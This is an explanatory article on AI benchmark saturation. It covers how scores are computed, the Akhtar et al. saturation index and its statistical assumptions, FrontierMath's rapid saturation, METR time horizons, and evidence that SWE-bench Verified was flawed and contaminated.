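# Benchmark saturation and the design of hard, publicly released AI evaluations

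## What is an AI benchmark, and what does it mean for one to be saturated?

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs, puzzles or simulated office work. Because the tasks and scoring rule are the same for every model, developers, customers and governments can compare scores directly. Much of the public argument about which model is best, or how dangerous a model is, relies on these scores.

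Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models have improved so much that the best ones score close together near the top of the scale, and the scores no longer show which of them is better. This now happens quickly. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes a warning from Stanford University's AI Index that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

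### How a question becomes a score

How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 are divisible by none of 2, 3 and 5? The answer to this invented question is 266,666. The question is far easier than anything in FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI maintains, but it can go through the same process, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes in detail.

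The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and budget during a test. Here it sends a prompt with the question, the expected answer type (an integer) and the rules. The model may reason at length and run short Python programs. It has a budget of 1,000,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, but the harness forces it to submit once it has used 660,000. The model submits a small Python function that returns the answer. A grader, which here is another program, runs the function and compares the result with the stored answer.

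If the function returns 266,666, the model gets 1 point. If the model correctly finds that eight numbers remain in every run of thirty and multiplies by the 33,333 complete runs, but leaves out the ten numbers at the end, the function returns 266,664. The model then gets 0, the same score as a model that submitted nothing, because there is no partial credit for a nearly correct argument.

Models don't give the same output every time, so testers often repeat each task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls each attempt a trial and distinguishes several ways of combining the results. Suppose a model has a two-in-three chance of answering the invented question correctly on each independent trial. Its pass@1, the expected share of tasks solved in a single attempt, is 67% on this question. Its pass@3, the chance of at least one success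 in three trials, is 1 − (1/3)³, or 96%. Its chance of succeeding all three times is (2/3)³, or 30%. Because these figures differ so much for the same model on the same question, readers need to know which measure a score uses.

A model's average score over all the questions goes on a leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Some leaderboards combine several tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, publishes an Intelligence Index that is a weighted average of nine tests. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company runs four of the tests once per task and each of the others either three or five times.

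A benchmark score depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test, and on computing resources as well as on the model itself. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of turn-based puzzle environments in which a player has to work out the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward the notes it chose to keep. The same model at the same effort setting scored 98.6% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. In Anthropic's internal experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of practical work at a computer's command line, the best-resourced setup and the worst differed by 6 percentage points, which is enough to reorder the leading models when only a point or two separates them.

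### Floor, ceiling and what lies between

The ceiling of a benchmark is the highest score a model can reach on it. This is usually 100% in theory, but it can be lower in practice because a correct solution earns nothing if the stored answer is wrong. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a revision of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

The floor is the bottom of a benchmark's usable scale. It is about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, because a model can score that by guessing blindly. The answers to FrontierMath problems are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, which are hard to guess, so its floor is close to zero. Models' scores can bunch at the floor as well as at the ceiling. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models $300 of computing per problem to prove or disprove 68 mathematical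 conjectures that were open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored 0%. Nobody can rank those four from that result, even if one came close on a dozen problems and another made no progress.

Headroom is the part of the scale that no current model has reached. In those first results FrontierMath Erdős had 97 points of it.

The most careful definition of saturation, from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), requires that the top models' scores be too close to separate statistically and near the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are close but not near the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation. Suppose luck can shift a result on a test by 3 points. Five top models scoring between 94% and 96% would show that the test is saturated, while scores between 39% and 41% would show only stagnation. Perhaps the stagnated models all lack the same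 ability, or perhaps the test is too noisy or too blunt to register real differences, and a new kind of model may well spread the scores out again. Akhtar and colleagues rated 29 of 60 language benchmarks as highly saturated, using an index of how tightly the top five scores cluster.

People in the field often use "saturated" more loosely, for any very high score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". That was its best result with the more generous harness. With the plainer one, it scored less than two-thirds of the maximum, so whether the benchmark had headroom left depended on the harness, which is software separate from the questions.

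### Human level is a different line

A test can still be useful after a machine matches people on it. One example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In its annual contest, which began in 2010, programs had to name the object in a photograph. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right label was not among the program's five best guesses.

A benchmark can still measure progress after machines outperform people on it, as the ImageNet contest shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives an error rate of 28.2% for the best entry in 2010 and 5.1% for the better of two people who labelled the images by hand. The 2015 winner had passed the human figure with an error rate of 3.57%, according to Deep Learning Notes' *ImageNet and ILSVRC*. The winners of the next two years reached 2.99% and 2.25%, removing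 more than a third of the remaining error. Saturation came later, and Akhtar and colleagues note that most new models now score near the ceiling.

The human figure was also an unreliable baseline, because it came from one practised person and a different volunteer would have produced a different one. Many tests have no comparable human figure, which is another reason to define saturation by the spread of the models' own scores.

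A benchmark can saturate without having failed as a test. If its questions capture the intended skill, a cluster of models near the ceiling means that the models have that skill. Akhtar and colleagues make this point and treat saturation as neutral. Saturation becomes a problem when the cluster hides differences that matter, for instance because the questions cover only the easy part of a subject. A saturated test can also remain useful. Anthropic recommends moving tasks that a system passes almost every time into a regression suite, a set of checks that developers run after each change to catch a skill that has got worse.

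### From MMLU to FrontierMath

MMLU was for years the standard general test of language models. It dates from 2020 and has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. When it became too easy, researchers built a harder version, MMLU-Pro, which has since become too easy as well. Artificial Analysis lists it under "legacy evaluations". GPQA Diamond lasted longer. It is a set of graduate-level science questions that specialists wrote so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its Intelligence Index on 4 September 2026, calling it "an exceptional scientific reasoning evaluation that has now been saturated".

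*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a mathematics benchmark meant to be far beyond the ability of existing models. When it was announced in November 2024, the best models already scored above 90% on two older mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH. More than 60 mathematicians wrote new, unpublished problems for it that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. None of the six models tested in the first round solved more than 2% of them.

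Models surpassed that score within two months. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the top FrontierMath score at 2% at the start of 2025, or 24% after OpenAI's o3 model, and at 40.7% at the end of the year. The median forecast in the survey it reviews was very close, at 40%. Forecasts for 2026 were too low. In August 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd, who was more bullish than most of his forecasting panel, estimated that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that models passed 32% before the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026.

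Epoch had meanwhile added a harder level to FrontierMath, Tier 4, in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers each condensed a few weeks of research into one problem with a checkable answer. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that the top score at launch was about 5% and that all attempts by all models together had solved 3 of the 50 problems. On its page of samples, Epoch suggested that AI might not solve some of the Tier 4 problems for decades. Fourteen months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 problems that remained after the corrections of June 2026, and it solved the one problem that no model had solved before. That problem's author, the mathematician Jay Pantone, remarked that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own.

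Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, according to 量子位, but the benchmark meets the stricter definition slightly less clearly. It has 43 problems, each worth about 2.3 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%, about three problems behind Astra, a gap that luck could explain. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, about six problems behind Astra, which is harder to attribute to luck. Tier 4 clearly meets the other half of the definition, because the leader scored close to the maximum.

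An unfair advantage for OpenAI's model can't be the main explanation for the rise in FrontierMath scores. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, but Anthropic's model also scored above 90% without such access.

The models mastered one kind of mathematics here, very hard problems with known answers that a program can check. Todd had expected a wider gap between solving such problems and making original discoveries. Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026, so the gap was narrower than expected, though the nearly empty FrontierMath Erdős scoreboard suggests that it had not closed.

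### Where the general tests stand

Artificial Analysis keeps a "legacy" list of 14 tests on its methodology page, which is a convenient record of benchmarks that have been saturated or replaced. The list includes MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, MATH-500, the programming test LiveCodeBench, and AIME 2025, which uses questions from the 2025 edition of an American school mathematics contest. Being listed does not prove that a test is saturated, since several were replaced by newer versions of themselves. These include Terminal-Bench, the physics test CritPt, and Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of expert questions whose revised version has 1,000 items.

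Replacing tests in an index restores headroom, but scores from the old and new versions can't be compared directly. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when Artificial Analysis released version 4.0 of its index in January 2026, with the next two models at 49 and 48. The top score fell because the scale had changed, not because the models had become worse. Artificial Analysis has since released version 5.0.

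### Why tests of cyber skill are a special case

Some benchmarks measure how well a model can attack or defend computer systems, and describing them requires a few security terms. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone break its security. An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability. A capture-the-flag task is a security puzzle that the player solves by retrieving a hidden string of text. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers can try out multi-step attacks.

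These tests saturate like any others, but the consequences are more serious. A customer who can't tell two models apart on a science exam loses little. A government may need to know whether a new model is a better hacker than the last one. If both get full marks on its only test, it learns the minimum each can do, but not which is more capable. Constantin reports that in the summer of 2026, US federal agencies were working towards a 1 August deadline to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most advanced models, which were outpacing the existing tests.

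A realistic test of attack skills is also riskier to publish than a mathematics test. If the answers to a mathematics test leak, the test is spoiled and its owners have to write another. A realistic test of attack skills is dual-use, meaning useful for both protection and harm. A defender can use its collection of real vulnerabilities to measure a model or train a better one, but the same collection may give an attacker a place to start.

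## How is saturation measured, and what predicts it?

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models, and the simplest way to detect this is to set a cut-off. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 open-weight models on sorting short requests by what the user wants, and counted a benchmark as saturated once more than half of the models scored above 80%. On one benchmark, SNIPS, 32 of the 41 did. They included BLOOM-7B, which scored 91.4% on SNIPS but did very badly elsewhere, so a high SNIPS score is now weak evidence of a model's ability.

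A cut-off can also mislead. If 41 models had scores spread evenly from 81% to 99%, the benchmark would count as saturated under this rule even though it could still rank them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, uses a cut-off of 90% for the best models but also measures spread, as the standard deviation of scores among models released at about the same time. As the spread approaches zero, the benchmark stops being useful. Spread is the right thing to measure, but interpreting it also requires knowing the number of questions, because a two-point gap is meaningful on a test with 10,000 questions but amounts to a single question on a test with 50.

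The index that Akhtar and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 compares the spread of the top scores with how much those scores could vary by chance.

### The saturation index, step by step

The index covers the top five models on a leaderboard, but its calculation uses only the best score, the fifth-best score and the number of questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 88%.

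The first step is to estimate each score's standard error, the typical amount by which luck moves it. For a score s, written as a fraction, on n independent questions, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). Akhtar and colleagues replace n with a smaller "effective" number of questions, n^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Their default α is 0.5, so the 1,000 questions count as about 32, the square root of 1,000, and the standard errors of the two scores are 4.8 and 5.8 percentage points.

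The standard error of the difference between the scores is then the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or 7.5 points here.

R is the gap between the first and fifth scores divided by that combined error. In the example, R is 4 / 7.5, or 0.53, so the gap is about half the error.

The index is exp(−R²), which gives 0.75. It would be 1 if the first and fifth models had tied exactly, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues sort the results into five bins:

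| Index | Saturation |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | Very low |
| 0.01 to 0.3 | Low |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | Moderate |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | High |
| 0.9 and above | Very high |

The invented test therefore has high saturation.

The index is easy to compute from public leaderboards, and other researchers have already used it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) extended it to seven writing benchmarks, and the calculation took seconds. The index fits these benchmarks less well because its error formula is suited to scores that are proportions of correct answers. Akhtar and colleagues warn that scores from judges need a separate error estimate.

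### What the square root assumes

Depending on the choice of α, the same two scores on the same test can fall into three different bins. If all 1,000 questions count in full (α = 1), the combined error in the example drops from 7.5 points to 1.3, R rises to 2.99, and the index falls to about 0.0001, in the "very low" bin. At α = 0.75, the index is 0.20, in the "low" bin.

Taking the square root amounts to assuming that 1,000 questions carry as much information as 32 independent ones. Akhtar and colleagues say they did this to avoid "an overly strong dependence" on the size of the test, which is a practical reason rather than an estimate of how noisy the scores are.

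Some discount to the number of questions is reasonable. Questions are often related, so a model that can answer one can usually answer others like it, and each related question adds less information than an independent one would. Leaderboard scores may also come from different harnesses, which can change a result by several points. But neither problem grows neatly with the square root of the number of questions. The default setting treats a 100-question test as if it had 10 questions and a 10,000-question test as if it had 100, regardless of how well the questions were written.

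The true error may be even smaller than the full-count formula gives, because the formula treats the two scores as if the models had taken different exams, when they answered the same questions. In the example, the best model got 80 questions wrong and the fifth-best got 120 wrong. If the 80 were all among the 120, the weaker model never succeeded where the stronger one failed, and luck would be a very poor explanation for the gap. Readers can't check this from a leaderboard that lists only total scores.

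Akhtar and colleagues publish the figures behind five of their cases. The last column below gives the result of their calculation when every question is counted, to show how much depends on the discount.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Published index | Index with full count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
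| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | 0.0002 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | Below 0.0001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | Below 0.0001 (very low) |

All five benchmarks move down by at least one bin, but their order hardly changes. LiveBench is the most crowded at the top under both settings, and Humanity's Last Exam is the least. The index therefore seems fairly trustworthy for ranking these benchmarks, but much less so for deciding whether the leaders on any one of them can be told apart.

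The default probably overstates the noise. The paper also gives a conventional test, under which two models are statistically indistinguishable if the gap between them is less than 1.96 standard errors. The gap on Humanity's Last Exam is 1.23 standard errors, so its top models should count as indistinguishable. Yet the paper describes that benchmark as retaining "strong discriminative power". That is almost certainly right, since 11 points on 2,500 questions is a large difference, but it is inconsistent with the standard error that the formula gives.

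The index can also be checked by calculating its value for five equally good models. If their scores differed only through independent errors of the assumed size, the best and worst would be about 1.6 standard errors apart on average, which gives an index near 0.07. The index would reach 0.7 only about one time in forty, yet nearly half of the benchmarks in the study reached it. This may be partly because the top five models on a long leaderboard have closer scores than five models picked at random. Errors much smaller than the formula assumes would have the same effect.

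### The index does not detect a ceiling

Closely bunched top scores count as saturation only if they are also near the benchmark's ceiling, which the index doesn't measure. Nobody knows the true ceiling of most benchmarks, so Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score so far instead. This places the best model at the ceiling however low its score.

LiveBench, a general test that its makers update regularly, has a higher index than MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, even though its top models scored lower. They scored around 79%, while the top five on MATH-500 scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The paper suggests that LiveBench is a case of stagnation.

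For the same gap in scores, the formula even gives a higher index when models get about half of the questions right than when they get nearly all of them right, because chance affects scores most in the middle of the scale and least near the top. On a 1,000-question test, a four-point gap between 52% and 48% gives an index of 0.90, while the same gap between 99% and 95% gives 0.41. This is statistically sound, but it means that a high index alone can't show that models have mastered a task, so readers also need to see the top score.

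### A study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues used the index to look for features that make a benchmark last. They found mentions of 190 benchmarks in 61 documents in which major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, reported test results between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. The final set had 60 benchmarks, between 1 and 114 months old. Twenty-three researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark under a fixed scheme, with a second review of every entry.

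The 29 benchmarks rated as highly saturated all had an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of them scored 0.9 or above. The sample consists largely of tests that developers like to report, so the 48% share is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. The share also reflects the models available at the time. The leading entries for GPQA Diamond, for instance, were 2025 models such as GPT-5, with the top five between 82.9% and 87.7%.

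The study tested six hypotheses. The group sizes for authorship come from Akhtar and colleagues' conference version.

| Expected to saturate faster | Groups | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
| English-only tests | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | Higher rate, attributed to age |
| Tests not written by people | 24 expert, 13 part-automatic, 18 crowdsourced, 5 synthetic | Expert tests lower than crowdsourced at similar ages; synthetic tests low but new |
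| Tests with closed answers, such as multiple choice | 28 closed, 31 open | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used tests | All 60 | Slight rise with age; no clear effect of use |
| Tests built from templates | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference |

The researchers then fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each property while holding the others fixed. A benchmark's age and number of questions had the most consistent effects. The paper concludes that saturation depends mainly on how long a benchmark has been exposed to developers and how finely it measures, and that most of the usual safeguards do little. This is the most systematic study available, but its data support some parts of that conclusion much better than others.

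### Number of questions and age

The finding that larger tests are less saturated partly follows from how the index is calculated. With the earlier invented scores of 92% and 88%, the index is 0.91 for a test of 100 questions and 0.41 for a test of 10,000. The same scores therefore count as very high saturation on the smaller test but only moderate saturation on the larger one.

Writing more questions is still good advice, because it reduces the role of luck. But the association isn't independent evidence of which benchmarks last. Finding such evidence would require showing that larger benchmarks also have wider raw gaps between the first and fifth models, since the raw gap is calculated without using the number of questions.

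Age isn't part of the formula, so a link between age and saturation would be more informative. The raw link is weak, and the trend was not statistically significant. Among benchmarks released within the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. If the three age groups were of similar size, that difference amounts to two or three benchmarks. The average index was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle group and 0.60 in the oldest.

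The case for age as a predictor therefore rests mostly on the regression. If older benchmarks tend to have more questions, their size would lower the index and mask an effect of age in the raw comparison, but the regression could still detect it. The regression accounts for 88% of the variation in the index. However, it has at least nine kinds of predictor and only 60 cases, so it could fit those cases closely and still predict poorly for a new benchmark. Some of the fit also comes from the number of questions, which is part of the formula for the index.

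The list of predictors doesn't include difficulty, although the researchers recorded the best score in each benchmark's original paper. A test on which the best model starts at 2% should last longer than one on which it starts at 60%. Without a term for difficulty, the regression can't show whether old tests saturate because developers have had years to work on them or because people wrote easier questions in 2018.

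Popularity had little association with saturation once age was taken into account. Benchmarks with more citations had a higher average index, but after adjusting for age the correlation was 0.22, with a p-value of 0.12. (The p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least that strong if there were none. By convention, researchers want it below 0.05.) The correlation with the number of developers' reports that mention a benchmark was only 0.05. However, all 60 benchmarks had to be fairly well known to be included, so the sample has few obscure tests to compare with the famous ones.

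### What "no difference" is worth

The most quoted result is probably that hiding test data, the usual defence against contamination, "shows no protective effect", in the words of the abstract. Akhtar and colleagues also list private test sets under "Myth Busting" in slides from June 2026.

The study gives no evidence that privacy protects benchmarks from saturation, but with only four private benchmarks, it also gives hardly any evidence that privacy doesn't help. Even if privacy gave complete protection and none of the four were saturated, a simple count of saturated benchmarks could not have established the effect at the usual 5% threshold. Four benchmarks drawn at random from the 60, of which 31 were not saturated, would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. The February 2026 preprint classed eight benchmarks as private, and the conference version still gives that figure in places.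 Eight would be enough to detect complete protection but not a halving of the saturation rate.

The result on answer formats is more reliable. The two groups are similar in size (28 and 31 benchmarks) and age, so a large advantage for open-ended questions would probably have shown up. A moderate advantage might not have, because with groups this small, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 20 percentage points in the saturation rate.

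The p-value for templates (questions that follow a fixed pattern with changing details) was 0.10. With only 14 templated benchmarks, this result is better read as inconclusive than as showing no effect.

English-only tests were saturated more often than multilingual ones, but they were also older, at 48.9 months on average against 32.9. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that age largely explains the gap. Age may well contribute, but the raw trend is too shallow to explain much of it. The average saturation index rises by only 0.09 from the youngest group to the oldest, so a 16-month difference should add a few hundredths at most. Either age has a stronger effect than the raw figures suggest, or something else makes multilingual tests saturate less often. Models may be weaker in languages they have seen less of, as the original hypothesis assumed.

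### Do expert-written tests last longer?

Of the safeguards studied, only expert authorship appeared to help. Crowdsourced benchmarks, whose questions come from large numbers of paid or volunteer contributors, were saturated more often than expert-written ones. Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that earlier models failed, as expert-designed tests that had remained unsaturated for years.

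The expert-written and crowdsourced benchmarks differ strongly in age (p = 0.0017), because crowdsourcing was common in the earlier years of language benchmarks. The paper says that expert tests also do better at comparable ages, but splitting 24 expert and 18 crowdsourced benchmarks by age leaves only a handful in each cell. Difficulty also confounds the comparison, since people usually hire experts to write hard questions, and the hardness may be what keeps a test useful, whoever writes it. Expert-written tests can still saturate. MATH-500, which the paper's annotations list as expert-written, has a saturation index of 0.92.

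Akhtar and colleagues also recommend refreshing benchmarks with new questions, but the evidence for this is even weaker. Their published cases include two benchmarks designed to be updated regularly, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, with indices of 0.99 and 0.77. The paper's examples of designs that resist saturation are Dynabench, which collects questions that fool current models, the large task collection BIG-Bench, and a framework that tracks several measures at once. None of the three is among the 60 benchmarks, and the researchers excluded BIG-Bench because it lacked adequate results. The study doesn't test whether refreshing works, though it may still be a good idea, since new questions can at least replace ones that models have seen.

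Forty of the study's 60 benchmarks had documented faults, such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or overlap with training data. These were saturated more often than the other 20, but they were also older (51.5 months versus 30.9), and people have had more time to find faults in older tests. The direction of causation is therefore unclear. When models' scores cluster at the top of a faulty test's leaderboard, a regulator may wrongly conclude that the models have mastered a skill, when they have only reached the limit of what the test can measure.

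### An earlier survey of benchmark records

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) is older and much larger than the study of 60 benchmarks, and it follows benchmarks over time rather than at one moment. It uses results from Papers With Code, a public archive of test scores, to trace how the record rose on each of 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision from 2008 to mid-2021.

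To compare records on different scales, they divided each improvement by the test's total improvement to date. If the record on a test went from 40% to 60%, then 70%, then 72%, the total gain is 32 percentage points and the three steps count as 0.63, 0.31 and 0.06, shrinking as the curve flattens.

Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. For those with at least five records over at least a year, the researchers used a program to sort the curves by shape. It sorted 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, some of which had more than one measure:

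- 460 curves (43%) rose more or less steadily.
- 378 (35%) rose early and then flattened.
- 241 (22%) stayed flat for a time and then jumped.

Comparing the 35% with the later figure of 48% can't show that saturation has become more common, because the first is a share of curves, the second is a share of benchmarks, and the samples and definitions differ. Ott and colleagues also group saturation and stagnation together. The curve has the same shape whether the record stopped rising because the test reached its ceiling, methods stopped improving or researchers lost interest.

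The archive was also incomplete, and missing records can make performance on a benchmark look flat when it is still rising. Ott and colleagues checked a random sample of 365 papers that cited at least one of 20 datasets in the archive. They found 14 papers with a record the archive had missed, and estimated that it held about a third of all record results. Because the estimate is based on only 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to three-fifths.

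The survey adds evidence that flat stretches often end. Of the 619 curves in the two groups with a flat stretch, 241 (39%) later jumped. Some of those jumps were probably small in absolute terms, because the researchers scaled every curve to the same height before sorting them. But the data stop in 2021, before most of the models discussed here came out, and some of the 378 curves that stayed flat may have started climbing again since.

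## Why do models outgrow tests so quickly?

Older benchmarks are somewhat more likely to be saturated. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually tune their models to a test that stays the same, though they add that their data can't identify the cause. Rising scores have at least five possible explanations. Models may be getting better at the skill being tested. Developers may be training them specifically for the test. The training data may contain the questions and answers. Testers may be using better harnesses and spending more on computing. And if a test's tasks are all about equally hard, a modest gain in ability can produce a large jump in the score.

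### Real gains in ability

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research non-profit METR, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

Horizons have grown faster than even METR's staff expected. In January 2026 the longest was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours) because Opus 4.6 had nearly saturated METR's tasks too. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant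 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

The doubling time of METR's trend is more certain than any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation to allow for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

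Longer time horizons could partly reflect training on tasks like METR's. The open mathematics problems that Todd credits AI with solving are better evidence of real gains, because no training data could contain answers that nobody had found. So models have become more able, but it is harder to tell how much of the rise in scores on a particular test comes from that.

### A narrow band of difficulty

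Suppose the easiest task on a test takes a skilled person 15 minutes and the hardest takes four hours, 16 times as long. Time horizons have to double four times to cover that range, which takes 14.4 months at 3.6 months per doubling. The best model would therefore go from an even chance of completing the easiest task to an even chance of completing the hardest in about 14 months.

Suppose a test has equal numbers of tasks lasting 15 minutes, 30 minutes, one hour, two hours and four hours, and each doubling of a task's length halves a model's odds of success. A model with a 15-minute horizon would score 24%, and one with a four-hour horizon would score 76%. Another 14 months of progress would raise the score to 98%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that METR's original formula has this general form, but with a rate of decline fitted separately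 to each model.

A test designer who wanted models to solve the hardest tasks three years after the easiest would need the hardest to take about 1,000 times as long. If the easiest took ten minutes, the hardest would take four working weeks.

Most of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, fall within a narrow range of difficulty. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) lists 194 problems that should take a person less than 15 minutes, 261 that should take 15 minutes to an hour, 42 that should take one to four hours, and three that should take longer. A model that solved only the problems in the first two groups would score 91%.

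However, the time a task takes humans is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. The arithmetic above implies that models should solve 30-minute tasks about 14 months after two-minute ones, but in practice the gap should be much shorter. Difficulty rises far more between 30 minutes and five hours than between 3 and 30 minutes, although both are tenfold increases in human time.

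### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is also the best-documented case of contamination. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, draws its problems from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each problem includes a report of a fault or missing feature and the project's code from before programmers addressed it. The model has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see, which check that the fix works and that it hasn't broken anything else. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

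OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures.

OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers checked each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82. In 49 of these, the tests required a detail that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests failed any solution that lacked a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. The other seven had various other flaws.

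If nobody could solve those 82 problems fairly, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, which the leading model had almost reached. That limit is approximate because OpenAI called the flawed problems "extremely difficult or impossible", so some might be solvable. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the software being repaired, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

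OpenAI then looked for signs of exposure to the problems in models from three developers: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It gave GPT-5 the official fix for each problem and 15 turns to draw out what the tested model had already learned. A judge model rated the replies, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one problem. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and its fix.

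This is very strong evidence of exposure, because a model could hardly guess the wording of a comment. It is weaker evidence that exposure raised scores. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it gives no figures for this and doesn't say how many problems each model could recite. Its conclusion that further gains mostly reflected exposure therefore goes beyond the evidence it published.

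OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer, and the same probing found fewer and milder signs of exposure, with no model reproducing a complete fix. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the top score on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. It did not name another replacement, but called for experienced developers to write new, purpose-built tests.

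### How many points is contamination worth?

Wu and colleagues tried to measure the effect by separating problems that a model had probably seen from those it probably hadn't. To test whether the model had trained on a project's code, they gave it the beginnings of distinctive lines that recur in the project and counted how often it completed them exactly. They then checked whether the official fix was still in the project's public code just before the model's training data ended. They counted a problem as contaminated if both checks were positive.

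The method was tested on three open models with known training data. Given one contaminated and one clean item, it could identify the contaminated one about nine times in ten.

For most of the leading entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in October 2025, the method left 174 of the 500 problems as clean. The top entry scored 78.8% on the full set and 74.7% on the clean one, a relative drop of 5.2%. The largest drop among the top ten was 11.8%. The equivalent figure for 2023 was 42.5%, so contamination seems to have mattered much more for early models than for later ones.

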